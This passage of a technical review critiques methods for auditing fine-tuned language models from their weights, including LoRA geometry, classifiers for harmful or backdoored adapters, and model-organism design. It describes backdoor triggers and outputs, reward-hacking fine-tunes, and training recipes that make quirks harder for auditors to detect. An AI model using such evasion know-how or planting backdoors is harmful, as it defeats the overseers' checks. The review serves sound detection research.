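The low cosine follows from how LoRA trains. B does nearly all the learning, while A moved by only about 1.5% of its norm, and the update can respond only to the 64 input directions in A. Suppose that training without this restriction would make the change G. With A almost fixed, the adapter learns roughly GP, where P keeps the part of each input that lies in those 64 directions. If A picks r directions at random out of d, P keeps a share r/d of G's energy on average. For two independent starts,

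energy of each update ≈ (r/d)‖G‖²

inner product of the two ≈ (r/d)²‖G‖²

cosine ≈ r/d = 64/2,560 = 0.025

Two adapters that learned exactly the same thing should therefore have a cosine of about 0.025. The calculation is simplified, because some matrices take inputs with more than 2,560 dimensions, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

It also explains why the traits keep the same arrangement when the starting point changes. If two traits would have a cosine of c without the restriction, their adapters have a cosine of about c when they share a starting point and about 0.025c when they don't. All the similarities shrink by the same factor, which the researchers measured as 0.0265. The similarities between traits followed almost the same pattern for the two starts, with a correlation of 0.997. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was also closer to its original than to any of the other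 133.

The shrinkage depends on the training setup. *20Feb n plus*, a model card from persona-shattering-lasr on Hugging Face, compares four rank-4 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that differ in random seed. Their average cosine was about 0.12, far above the 0.001 that the formula gives for rank 4 in 4,096 dimensions, possibly because A moved further from its starting point in these runs.

A cosine near zero between an unknown adapter and a known sycophantic one is therefore not evidence that they learned different things. This is a problem for judging new models by a PCA of preference-trained adapters. If the adapters in *You Snooze, You Lose* had different starting matrices, that may also explain why their safety updates looked nearly unrelated despite having similar effects on activations.

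### The same factors in activations

If the factors reflect something about the model and not just LoRA's coordinates, they should also appear without any change to the weights. To test this, the researchers gave the unmodified model each constitution as an instruction, averaged its activations over its answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without any instruction, producing one activation vector per adjective.

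They then compared the positions of the 134 adjectives in the two spaces using a Procrustes fit, which rotates and rescales one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The fit explained 74% of the variance in the positions on the five factors, versus 4% after shuffling. It explained 54% when they used principal components instead of factors.

This is good evidence that training and prompting move the model in related ways. However, the same constitutions produced both the training data and the instructions, so quirks of wording could appear in both. According to the draft, independent constitutions and new questions would make a stronger test.

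### Adding a factor to the model

Because each factor is a merge of adapters, the researchers could add it to the unmodified model at different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers to 24 prompts on each Big Five trait, from 1 to 7, without being told which version had written them. The table shows how much the score for the matching trait changed when the researchers subtracted or added a factor scaled to the norm of one typical adapter. The draft gives this dose as two adapters, an error the project later corrected. Selectivity is how steeply the most affected trait changed, divided by the average for the other four. The selectivity figures come from *Behaviour*, a page on the project's website.

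| Factor | Trait scored | Subtracted | Added | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.2 |

All five factors moved their target traits in the expected direction, and larger doses had larger effects. Warmth was highly specific in this test. Fearful withdrawal had a strong effect but was not specific, since it changed the other traits almost as much as its target, emotional stability. Some increases were small because the unmodified model already scored high, for example 5.7 out of 7 on conscientiousness.

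Whether a factor seems to predict behaviour also depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire written for people, the adapters' agreeableness scores correlated at −0.15 with the judge's scores. The unmodified model agreed with almost every statement, which distorts the results. On TRAIT, a benchmark of 1,600 scenarios, agreeableness scores correlated at 0.82 with the adapters' positions on the warmth factor.

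The factors also cover only the kinds of difference in the collection. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task, and trained a control on honest examples. Both updates extended only about 1% as far along the five factors as a typical trait adapter did, and the judge found no significant difference in personality between the two models. An auditor who looked only at these factors could not detect reward hacking.

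### A direction that comes from the recipe

The second stage of training resembled the one in *Persona Cartography*. Each model wrote 12,000 transcripts in which it reflected or conversed in character, and the researchers trained a second adapter on them. They then merged the two adapters, giving the second a weight of 0.25.

The 134 second-stage adapters had much in common. On average, 15% of each adapter's energy lay along the direction of their mean. Their cosines with this direction were nearly equal, averaging 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Adapters for opposite adjectives had a cosine of −0.08 after the first stage but +0.12 after the second, much like warm and cold in the three-adapter example before centring.

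Adding the shared direction to the unmodified model made it start answering in the first person as a character in the situation, instead of giving formatted advice addressed to "you". At about five times the strength found in a finished persona, 46% of answers were in character, compared with none when the direction was not added. A mixture of the same adapters with half the signs reversed, which cancels most of the shared part, did not have this effect.

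The researchers then ran the second stage with a constitution for a helpful assistant with no distinctive personality. According to *Stage two*, another page on the website, the five resulting adapters had an average cosine of 0.30 with the shared direction, or 78% of the value for the personality adapters. Most of the direction therefore comes from the recipe. It seems to encode first-person narration, which the model learns whatever character it plays.

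PCA removes most of this direction when it subtracts the average, but an auditor with one model has no average to subtract. In an SVD of a single update, the recipe's direction could appear among the largest components, where the auditor could easily mistake it for the trait. Its size is also a poor guide to its effect on personality. The researchers added it to the first-stage adapters for 15 adjectives at 1.28 times its normal dose. This closed only 28% of the gap in trait strength between those adapters and the full personas, and the gain was not statistically significant.

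Even the adapters without a personality were not neutral. Each one's nearest neighbour among the 134 was "unemotional", which fits their constitution's description of a character neither warm nor cold.

### Mixtures and an empty region

If the factors were independent controls, a mixture's effect would be the sum of its parts' effects. Baines and colleagues found this to be roughly true when they combined adapters on Llama. On Qwen, the researchers tested ten mixtures of the Big Five axes and found a median error of 53% of the predicted effect, about two and a half times the noise in the judge's scores. The predictions were roughly right for mixtures whose parts reinforced one another, but not for those whose parts opposed one another. Cosines and components describe the weights exactly, but a transformer responds nonlinearly to its weights, so adding updates need not add their behavioural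 effects.

The most ambitious interpretation of the geometry also failed. The researchers searched for the largest gap between the adapters and found a direction 54.8 degrees from the nearest adapter, a much wider gap than random directions gave. They first interpreted this direction as a disposition that English has no word for, then tested that interpretation in three ways.

They applied the same combination of traits to the activation vectors from prompting. The gap was 47.8 degrees, but shuffling the combination gave 47.7. They also trained adapters for three adjectives that seemed to fit, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant". These were 66 to 87 degrees from the direction, further than adapters they already had. Finally, they added the direction to the model. Its position among the factors predicted the judge's scores no better than a random direction's did (correlations of 0.74 and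 0.73). Adding it also made the model's text break down at a dose where two comparison directions did not.

The adapters leave a gap in weight space, but any finite set of adapters has a widest gap somewhere. The geometry alone doesn't guarantee that a model moved into that gap will behave in a coherent new way.

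## Judging a new model by comparison with known ones

An auditor who has reference models with known traits can check which of them a new model's update resembles. But models with the same trait often share other things, such as a training method, a dataset or a random seed, and any of these could cause the resemblance.

### Contrastive weight vectors

To build a reference direction for a trait, a researcher fine-tunes one base model twice, once on examples of the trait and once on examples of its opposite. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the contrastive weight vector is

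w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

The base weights cancel, and so does any change that both runs made. The auditor then computes the cosine similarity between w and the new model's update.

In the three-dimensional PCA example, the curious adapter, (4, 0, 1), has a cosine of 0.87 with the warm adapter, (4, 2, 0), only because both learned the same style of writing. Subtracting the cold adapter from the warm one removes that style and gives w = (0, 4, 0), which has a cosine of zero with the curious adapter. But even the warm adapter has a cosine of only 0.45 with w, because the shared style makes up most of the adapter's length.

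Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, used such vectors mainly to change behaviour, for example to make a model less sycophantic. They also measured how similar fine-tuning updates were to an "evil" direction. They present the results as preliminary evidence that this similarity can reveal emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. If further work confirms this, developers could monitor the similarity during training and notice a problem that no test prompt had yet revealed.

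It is hard to know how high a cosine should worry an auditor. Two random vectors with eight billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.01 is about 900 times the random level. But exceeding the random level is weak evidence of a shared trait, because updates to the same model tend to overlap whatever the training was for, as Ponkshe and colleagues found for maths and harmful training. A better baseline is the cosine with an update from similar training without the trait, such as training on good medical advice instead of bad. A low cosine isn't reassuring either, because LoRA adapters trained on the same data from different random starts can be almost perpendicular.

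The vector also contains every consistent difference between the two training sets. If the "evil" answers are blunt and the good ones polite, part of w will represent bluntness, and a harmless model trained to be blunt could resemble w.

### A classifier for 38 adapters

Another approach reduces each update to summary statistics and trains a classifier on labelled examples. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices.

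| Adapters | How Paul made them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Supervised training on preferred answers | 10 |
| Reversed harmlessness | DPO towards the more harmful answer | 8 |
| Reversed helpfulness | DPO towards the less helpful answer | 6 |
| Weakened refusal | Activation directions written into the adapter, with no training | 6 |
| Sycophancy | Activation directions written into the adapter, with no training | 4 |
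| Older adapters from a pilot | DPO | 4 |

The features describe the size, shape and direction of each matrix's update. The Frobenius norm and the largest singular values measure size, while measures such as stable rank and effective rank describe shape. The cosines between the update's top output directions and those of an average healthy adapter describe direction. In the classifier, the coefficients of the direction features were on average ten times as large as those of the shape features and thirty times as large as those of the size features.

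Paul reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adapter of one type scores higher than a randomly chosen adapter of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The classifier reached 1.00 in separating healthy from altered adapters and in all six pairwise comparisons among the healthy, reversed-harmlessness, reversed-helpfulness and weakened-refusal adapters.

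Paul then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. The reversed-harmlessness models complied with 26.6% of them on average, the reversed-helpfulness models with 15.3% and the healthy models with 11.2%. Across the healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance.

### What the perfect scores can support

The healthy and altered adapters differed in more than their behaviour. The healthy ones were trained by supervised fine-tuning with various random seeds, while the DPO ones all used the same seed. A classifier that had only learned to recognise DPO would separate them just as well.

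The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids this problem, because both used DPO with the same settings. But its test set contained only five adapters. If three were of one type and two of the other, there were six pairs to rank, and random guessing would rank all six correctly one time in ten. Paul also concludes that value matrices identify the training objective better than query matrices do, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.50, but with six pairs this is a difference of two correctly ranked pairs.

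The test adapters were not independent of the training ones either. Every DPO run used 200 examples, the same seed and one of six lengths between 50 and 2,000 steps, so adapters with the same objective are nearly snapshots of one run. The two objectives also used different prompts, so the classifier may have detected the dataset instead of the behaviour.

A PCA of the DPO updates has the same weakness. Its first component separated the two objectives perfectly and held 20.6% of the variance. Paul reports 14 adapters in the methods section but 18 in the results. The reported p-values fit 18, which suggests that the analysis included the four pilot adapters. Extra adapters for one objective could inflate the first component's share of the variance.

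The correlation of 0.72 gives no sign that the score measures how harmful an adapter is, beyond which group it belongs to. The ten healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and the fourteen DPO adapters near 0.999. If the score and compliance both separated these groups perfectly, but ranked the adapters within each group in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73.

Among the reversed-harmlessness adapters alone, the size of the update correlated with compliance at about 0.99, but both grew with the number of training steps. In the reversed-helpfulness adapters, size also grew with the number of steps, but compliance was only weakly related to it.

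Paul also trained the classifier on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on adapters made from activation directions. All of these scored as less altered than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. The advice is sensible, but this experiment is poor evidence for it because the models with these adapters could only repeat tokens. An automatic safety classifier marked 99.4% of their output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 responses. The failure also left sycophancy untested, since the only sycophancy adapters were in this group.

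### Two detectors of backdoored adapters

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used a similar classifier to look for backdoors. They computed five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, giving 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three models with two to three billion parameters, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration and tested on 50 of each. The classifier made no errors on any of the three models.

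The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate for such adapters could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning 100,000 clean adapters on a public site would produce thousands of false alarms. The setup describes the adapters as applied at layer 21, and an appendix contrasts this layer with layers that were not fine-tuned. The test adapters may therefore have changed only the layer that the detector examined, whereas ordinary adapters usually change many layers.

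In a check on Llama, the researchers translated the largest singular direction of the attention output update into tokens and looked for words like "HACKED", the backdoor's output. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, the first such word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such word. The classifier still made no errors at 1%, so it must have been using something other than a readable trace of the backdoor's output.

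*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that classify prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a model. A reference to a particular internet standard in the prompt made the backdoored adapters answer "BENIGN". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lelle computed the size of the update to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and measured how much these sizes varied within each adapter. This statistic perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones.

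It failed on Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUC for 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters was 0.645. Changing the random seed altered the statistic more than adding poisoned examples did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the variation in size was again uninformative, but the average size separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. That could be luck, because a useless statistic would separate three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle tried 19 statistics.

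### Why different statistics carry the signal

The table gives the AUC for each statistic used alone. The figures for the first study are averages over the four attention matrices, and the ranges cover its three models.

| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle, Qwen 1.5B | Lelle, Qwen 7B | Lelle, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
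| Variation in size between matrices | – | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Dominance of the largest singular values | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | – | – |
| Kurtosis (how heavy-tailed the entries are) | 0.79–0.98 | – | – | – |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate an update in a few strong directions, and their results agree with this. Lelle considers the idea refuted. Differences between the experiments could explain much of the conflict, but nobody has tested this directly.

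One difference is the variety of the clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight datasets, from maths problems to film reviews. Updates for such different tasks probably vary in size, which would hide any increase caused by a backdoor. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task with the same settings, and the clean ones differed by less than 3% in the variation statistic, so a tiny increase was visible. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest backdoored value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴.

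The backdoors' outputs differed too. An adapter for general instructions has to produce many kinds of text, so a fixed reply such as "HACKED" could add one unusually strong direction. Lelle's clean adapters already had to produce one of two words, and the backdoor reused one of them, so it may have needed no new output direction.

The studies also examined different matrices. Lelle's adapters changed both attention and MLP matrices, and poisoning enlarged the MLP updates most. Lelle cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3% by replacing the outputs of the MLP down-projections in four layers with those of a clean model. Doing the same with the attention value matrices in any four layers never brought the rate below 47%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices, so their backdoors had to work through those.

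### A fingerprint of training or a reading of the trait

A fingerprint shows how a model was trained, including the method, the data, the LoRA rank and even the seed, whereas a trait reading predicts what the model will do, however it was trained. The two are easy to confuse when every model with the trait was trained one way and every model without it was trained another way.

Three of Lelle's Qwen2.5-1.5B adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, had a higher variation statistic than any clean adapter but no working backdoor. The trigger succeeded on 0%, 0% and 1.7% of attempts, no more often than on a clean adapter. Two of the three, at 1.10 and 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, even exceeded the average of 1.085 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors usually worked.

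These are single runs, but they suggest that the statistic detects an attempt at poisoning and not the backdoor itself. It might respond to the contradictory labels that poisoning introduces, in which case ordinary labelling mistakes could also trigger it. A fingerprint can still be useful even if it doesn't show that the attempt worked, since most users would want to know that someone had tried to poison an adapter.

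Researchers need two comparisons to separate a trait from the fingerprint of the training procedure. They can train models towards different behaviour using the same procedure and prompts, and a reading of the trait should then differ between the models. They can also train models towards the same behaviour using different procedures, and the readings should then be similar.

### Compliance and refusal on the same prompts

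In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the first comparison on four models with seven to eight billion parameters. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them.

Their method, TRACE, starts with reference models trained only on harmful compliance, only on refusals or only on ordinary tasks. It averages the updates of the harmful group to get μ_C. For μ_N, it averages the other two groups, giving each equal weight. It then finds the combination of the two that best matches a new update φ:

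φ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with neither coefficient below zero

score = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

With the warm adapter, (4, 2, 0), and the cold one, (4, −2, 0), as references, a new update of (4, 1, 0) would be 0.75 times the warm adapter plus 0.25 times the cold one, so its warmth score would be 0.75. Doubling the update would double both coefficients and leave the score unchanged, so TRACE doesn't depend on the update's size. The shared writing style dilutes an update's cosine with w but not its TRACE score.

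Bao and colleagues first tested 760 models whose training data ranged from 0% to 100% harmful examples. The score followed the harmful share closely, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. They then compared TRACE with other methods, including one based on Paul's spectral statistics and one based on Weight Watch. The table gives the average AUC over the four models.

| Method | Harmful or ordinary training | Compliance or refusal, same prompts | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
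|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Weight Watch directions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

TRACE's score of 0.99 in the matched comparison is the strongest evidence so far that a comparison of weights can reflect the behaviour a model learned and not just the prompts it saw. The spectral statistics did worse than the size of the update alone. This result may understate Paul's classifier if the version Bao and colleagues used left out its direction features. Weight Watch was also used very differently from its original role as a live monitor. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored adapters, scored 0.15 in the matched comparison, so it usually ranked the refusing model as more suspicious.

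The matched pairs differ in more than compliance, because the refusals followed fixed templates while the harmful answers were varied text. Part of the score could therefore reflect the difference between learning a stock reply and learning to write freely. Bao and colleagues checked that answer length doesn't explain the result. A stronger control would use varied, safe answers to the same prompts, without outright refusals.

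Part of the second comparison used LoRA reference models to score fully fine-tuned ones. The scores' rank correlation with the harmful share stayed between 0.916 and 0.991. Yet in three of the four models, the directions separating harmful from harmless training in the two kinds of fine-tuning had a cosine of less than 0.01. The score can still work because it is a ratio, which stays the same if switching to full fine-tuning shrinks both coefficients by the same factor. In OLMo, the fourth model, the cosine was 0.951, which is surprisingly high for a rank-8 adapter and a full update.

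All these models came from supervised fine-tuning, so TRACE has not been tested on a change of training method, where Paul's classifier failed. Bao and colleagues also attacked 300 models with four kinds of jailbreak. Among models with the same base, the score's rank correlation with the attacks' success rate was between 0.72 and 0.93. These figures pool models trained to comply, to refuse and to do ordinary tasks, so they partly reflect differences between the groups, as Paul's correlation does. But the score and the success rate also tended to rise together within individual training runs.

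TRACE can measure only what its reference models represent. When Bao and colleagues tried it on backdoored models, the AUC was 0.23, so it usually ranked them as less suspicious than clean ones. Adding backdoored reference models raised the average AUC to 0.72, but it ranged from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. These reference models had the same trigger and the same kind of toxic output as the models under test. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have such reference models.

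### Comparing an update with clean models only

The method in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) needs no backdoored reference models. A script translates the fine-tuning update into tokens, compares it with 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes, and lists the unusual tokens on one page. GPT-6 Astra then reads that page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The test models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code, and the main backdoor redirected web requests by replacing ".test" with ".invalid" in the address.

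GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). If one in a thousand fine-tuned models had such a backdoor, about one flag in 27 would be correct.

Bulut also trained 640 clean models that saw ".invalid" as often as the backdoored ones did, but only when the prompt asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged only five, probably because the base model already used ".invalid" when asked, so training had nothing to change. The method therefore doesn't simply detect words from the training data. In a more direct test, Bulut removed the rows that revealed the backdoor from the 47 pages, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. It still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

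The brief matters because the same weight change can be an attack or a requested feature. When the brief allowed the switch to ".invalid", GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models. Classifiers that give only a score cannot make this distinction.

The method worked much worse on changes Bulut had not designed it for. GPT-6 Astra found 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra web request, none of 12 that altered one character of the address, and 2 of 16 harmful changes proposed by another language model. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These changed only attention matrices, while the more informative half of the page depends on the last layer's MLP.

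Running the models worked better. Bulut gave the base and fine-tuned models six ordinary coding tasks with correct answers and no trigger, then listed the tokens that were more likely under the fine-tuned models than under the base models. Given this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

### Models from other developers

Paul, Lelle, Bulut and the two larger teams all trained their own test models, usually with nearly the same recipe as their reference models. An auditor rarely knows the recipe behind a downloaded adapter. Bulut describes two earlier projects that come closer to this situation. One used a linear classifier on weight differences and did well on several public backdoor-detection benchmarks, but the classifier had to be trained on labelled clean and poisoned models. The other looked for models whose owners had removed their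 refusals, and measured false alarms on 37 harmless fine-tunes and merged models. It ran the models as well as examining their weights, and its weight-based signal responded to any low-rank edit, which would include an ordinary LoRA adapter.

A small change in the training recipe can make a detector useless. Lelle applied the threshold that had worked perfectly for rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B to adapters of other ranks. At rank 8 it missed all three backdoored adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged all three clean ones. Lelle could fix this by setting a new threshold for each rank, because an adapter's configuration file gives its rank. The file doesn't normally record the learning rate, the number of training steps or the dataset, all of which can also change the size of an update.

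## From a weight reading to a claim about a disposition

Suppose an auditor examines a new model's update and concludes that the model will flatter its users. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model acquired the trait in the training stage that the auditor examined.
2. That stage left a mark in the weights that the auditor's method can read.
3. The mark is specific to the trait.
4. The marked weights affect behaviour in the conditions that matter.

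If all four hold, the model is disposed to flatter its users in those conditions. Each premise fails in at least one realistic case.

### Traits already in the base model

If the base model already flattered people and fine-tuning left the habit alone, subtracting the base weights would leave an update with no trace of it, even though the released model would still flatter.

Fine-tuning can also activate behaviour that the base model was already capable of. Emergent misalignment seems to work partly this way, by activating a persona that existed before the harmful training. The weight update may then encode what activates the behaviour but little of the behaviour itself.

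An auditor could subtract an earlier checkpoint instead, but the larger difference can hide a small update from a later stage. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the size and "leverage" of each stage's update in released models. Leverage is how much an update changes the model's next-token predictions, divided by the effect of a random change of the same size. The first three rows below are for Olmo-3-7B and the last two are for OLMo-2-1B.

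| Training stage | Size relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two long stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.085% | 1,452 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.053% | 563 |

The difference between the final and pretrained weights is the sum of all the later updates. If supervised training moved the weights by 15% and preference training by 0.1%, in perpendicular directions, preference training would account for only (0.001/0.15)², or about 0.004%, of the combined energy. A trait from that stage could easily be missing from the top singular components, even though preference training has far more effect for its size. Going back into pretraining doesn't help either, because the leverage there is close to 1, so hundreds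 of thousands of training steps add up to a change with about as much effect as a random change of the same size.

Many frontier models have no suitable reference model, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery*. The auditor must then look for the mark in the fine-tuned matrix itself, where it is faint. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning caused only small relative changes in the singular values of most models, with the main exceptions among models that process images as well as text. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B consistently enlarged the top singular values, but the spectra before and after fine-tuning still largely overlapped.

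### Marks left by LoRA

The strongest new directions in a model fine-tuned with LoRA, called "intruder dimensions", may be a side effect of LoRA itself. In LLaMA2-7B, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on maths with a rank-2,048 adapter had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one.

The study then shrank the top intruder in each matrix. In one maths adapter, cutting it to 30% of its size lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on general text. The number of intruders also rose with the amount of forgetting and had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. Performance on the new task may still depend on the intruders, since shrinking one to 30% does not delete it. But it doesn't depend on their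 being so large, and an auditor notices them because of their size.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether supervised training and reinforcement learning change a model's weights differently. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained two models on an arithmetic card game, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The singular values hardly changed in either stage, but the singular directions rotated. The rotation angles were almost the same in both stages, rising from 25–30 degrees for the leading directions to nearly 90 degrees for the last.

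*The Path Not Taken* reports the opposite, that reinforcement learning barely rotated the top singular directions of the pretrained matrices, while supervised training rotated them much further. In one comparison, each method was applied separately to the same 14-billion-parameter base model, and the resulting models were matched on maths performance. This is better evidence than Jin and colleagues' paper, which is an early draft that still contains editing notes. Their paper defines the angles relative to the base model, but their reinforcement learning started from the supervised checkpoint, so the reinforcement learning curve may include rotation that supervised training had already caused.

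*The Path Not Taken* also gives auditors reason to be cautious about similarities between models. It examined five models that different teams had trained from the same base, using different data and reinforcement learning algorithms. The researchers compared pairs of these models and found that, in one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either model changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated the coordinates of some layers without altering what the model computes, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to the chance level in those layers. Where the weights change therefore depends heavily on the base model, and two updates can change the same weights without teaching the same trait.

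Reinforcement learning also seems to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. Much of this comes from rounding. Shiromani repeated OLMo-2-1B's preference training, which Mukherjee and colleagues would count as reinforcement learning, in full precision and then rounded the weights to bf16. In two runs, 47.8% and 47.9% of the rounded weights matched their starting values, almost exactly the 47.9% in the released model.

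The changes are sparse but not low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues measured average ranks above 99% of the maximum. A few directions could still produce most of the effect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the first singular component of each matrix's update and rescales it to the full update's norm. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same test and reports that models altered this way reason almost as well as fully trained ones.

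For LoRA adapters, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, traced the difference in concentration to a single step of the algorithm. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on maths problems in four ways:

- on reference solutions, as in ordinary supervised training
- on the model's own correct answers
- on the model's own answers, after subtracting the average reward for the prompt from each answer's reward
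- with GRPO, a full reinforcement learning method that includes the same subtraction

If three of four answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75, and subtracting it gives each correct answer a weight of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. This cancels much of what the four answers have in common. With the subtraction, the energy of the updates became more concentrated at every learning rate. Without it, the energy spread out at moderate learning rates, which were also the best ones for supervised training. An auditor who took a concentrated update as a sign of a narrow quirk could therefore be detecting the effect of this subtraction.

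### Why narrow training is easy to read

Most of the successful readings so far come from model organisms, which developers usually train on little besides the quirk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such narrow training makes the quirk easier to read. They ran 33 such models and their original versions on random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

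An AI agent with these results and five test prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The trace was still readable when the researchers compared the models with the original pretrained models, although that difference also included all the chat training. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no trace.

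Minder and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, the model can reduce its errors by representing baking whatever the prompt. Removing the shared direction made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting unrelated text.

Results from mixing in unrelated text support this explanation. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 extra documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. In the smallest Llama model, 4,000 extra documents reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false fact less well, so weaker learning may explain some of the reduction.

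Szablewski and colleagues tested this by matching how often their models showed each quirk. They built 61 models using seven training recipes, with quirks such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data does not reliably hide a quirk on its own: in eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

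Two other training methods made quirks much harder to find. The researchers added examples of each quirk to OLMo's original preference data and repeated that training stage. The resulting models were among the hardest to read in every family of quirks. The researchers also trained new models on the answers of existing organisms. The oracle identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms, although both groups showed the quirk about equally often.

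Researchers have not agreed on how to make a realistic model organism. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models trained on medical questions. It advises against mixing in chat data and recommends DPO over supervised training, followed by merging the weights partway back towards the base model.

These experiments read activations, but when two models process identical text, their activations can differ only if their weights do. Even so, the results may not carry over exactly to methods that read the weights directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues found models whose activations on ordinary text revealed little about a backdoor, even though the backdoor's words still ranked near the top of the decoded weight update. But weight readings also depend on how the model was trained. Rank truncation did well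 on AuditBench's document-trained models and badly on its transcript-trained ones.

A detection rate measured on model organisms therefore depends on how those organisms were trained as much as on the method. A method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may fail on one that acquired the same trait as a small part of ordinary training. Failure on a narrowly trained model is more informative, because a method that misses an easy case will probably miss harder ones.

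### Marks of a topic and marks of a trait

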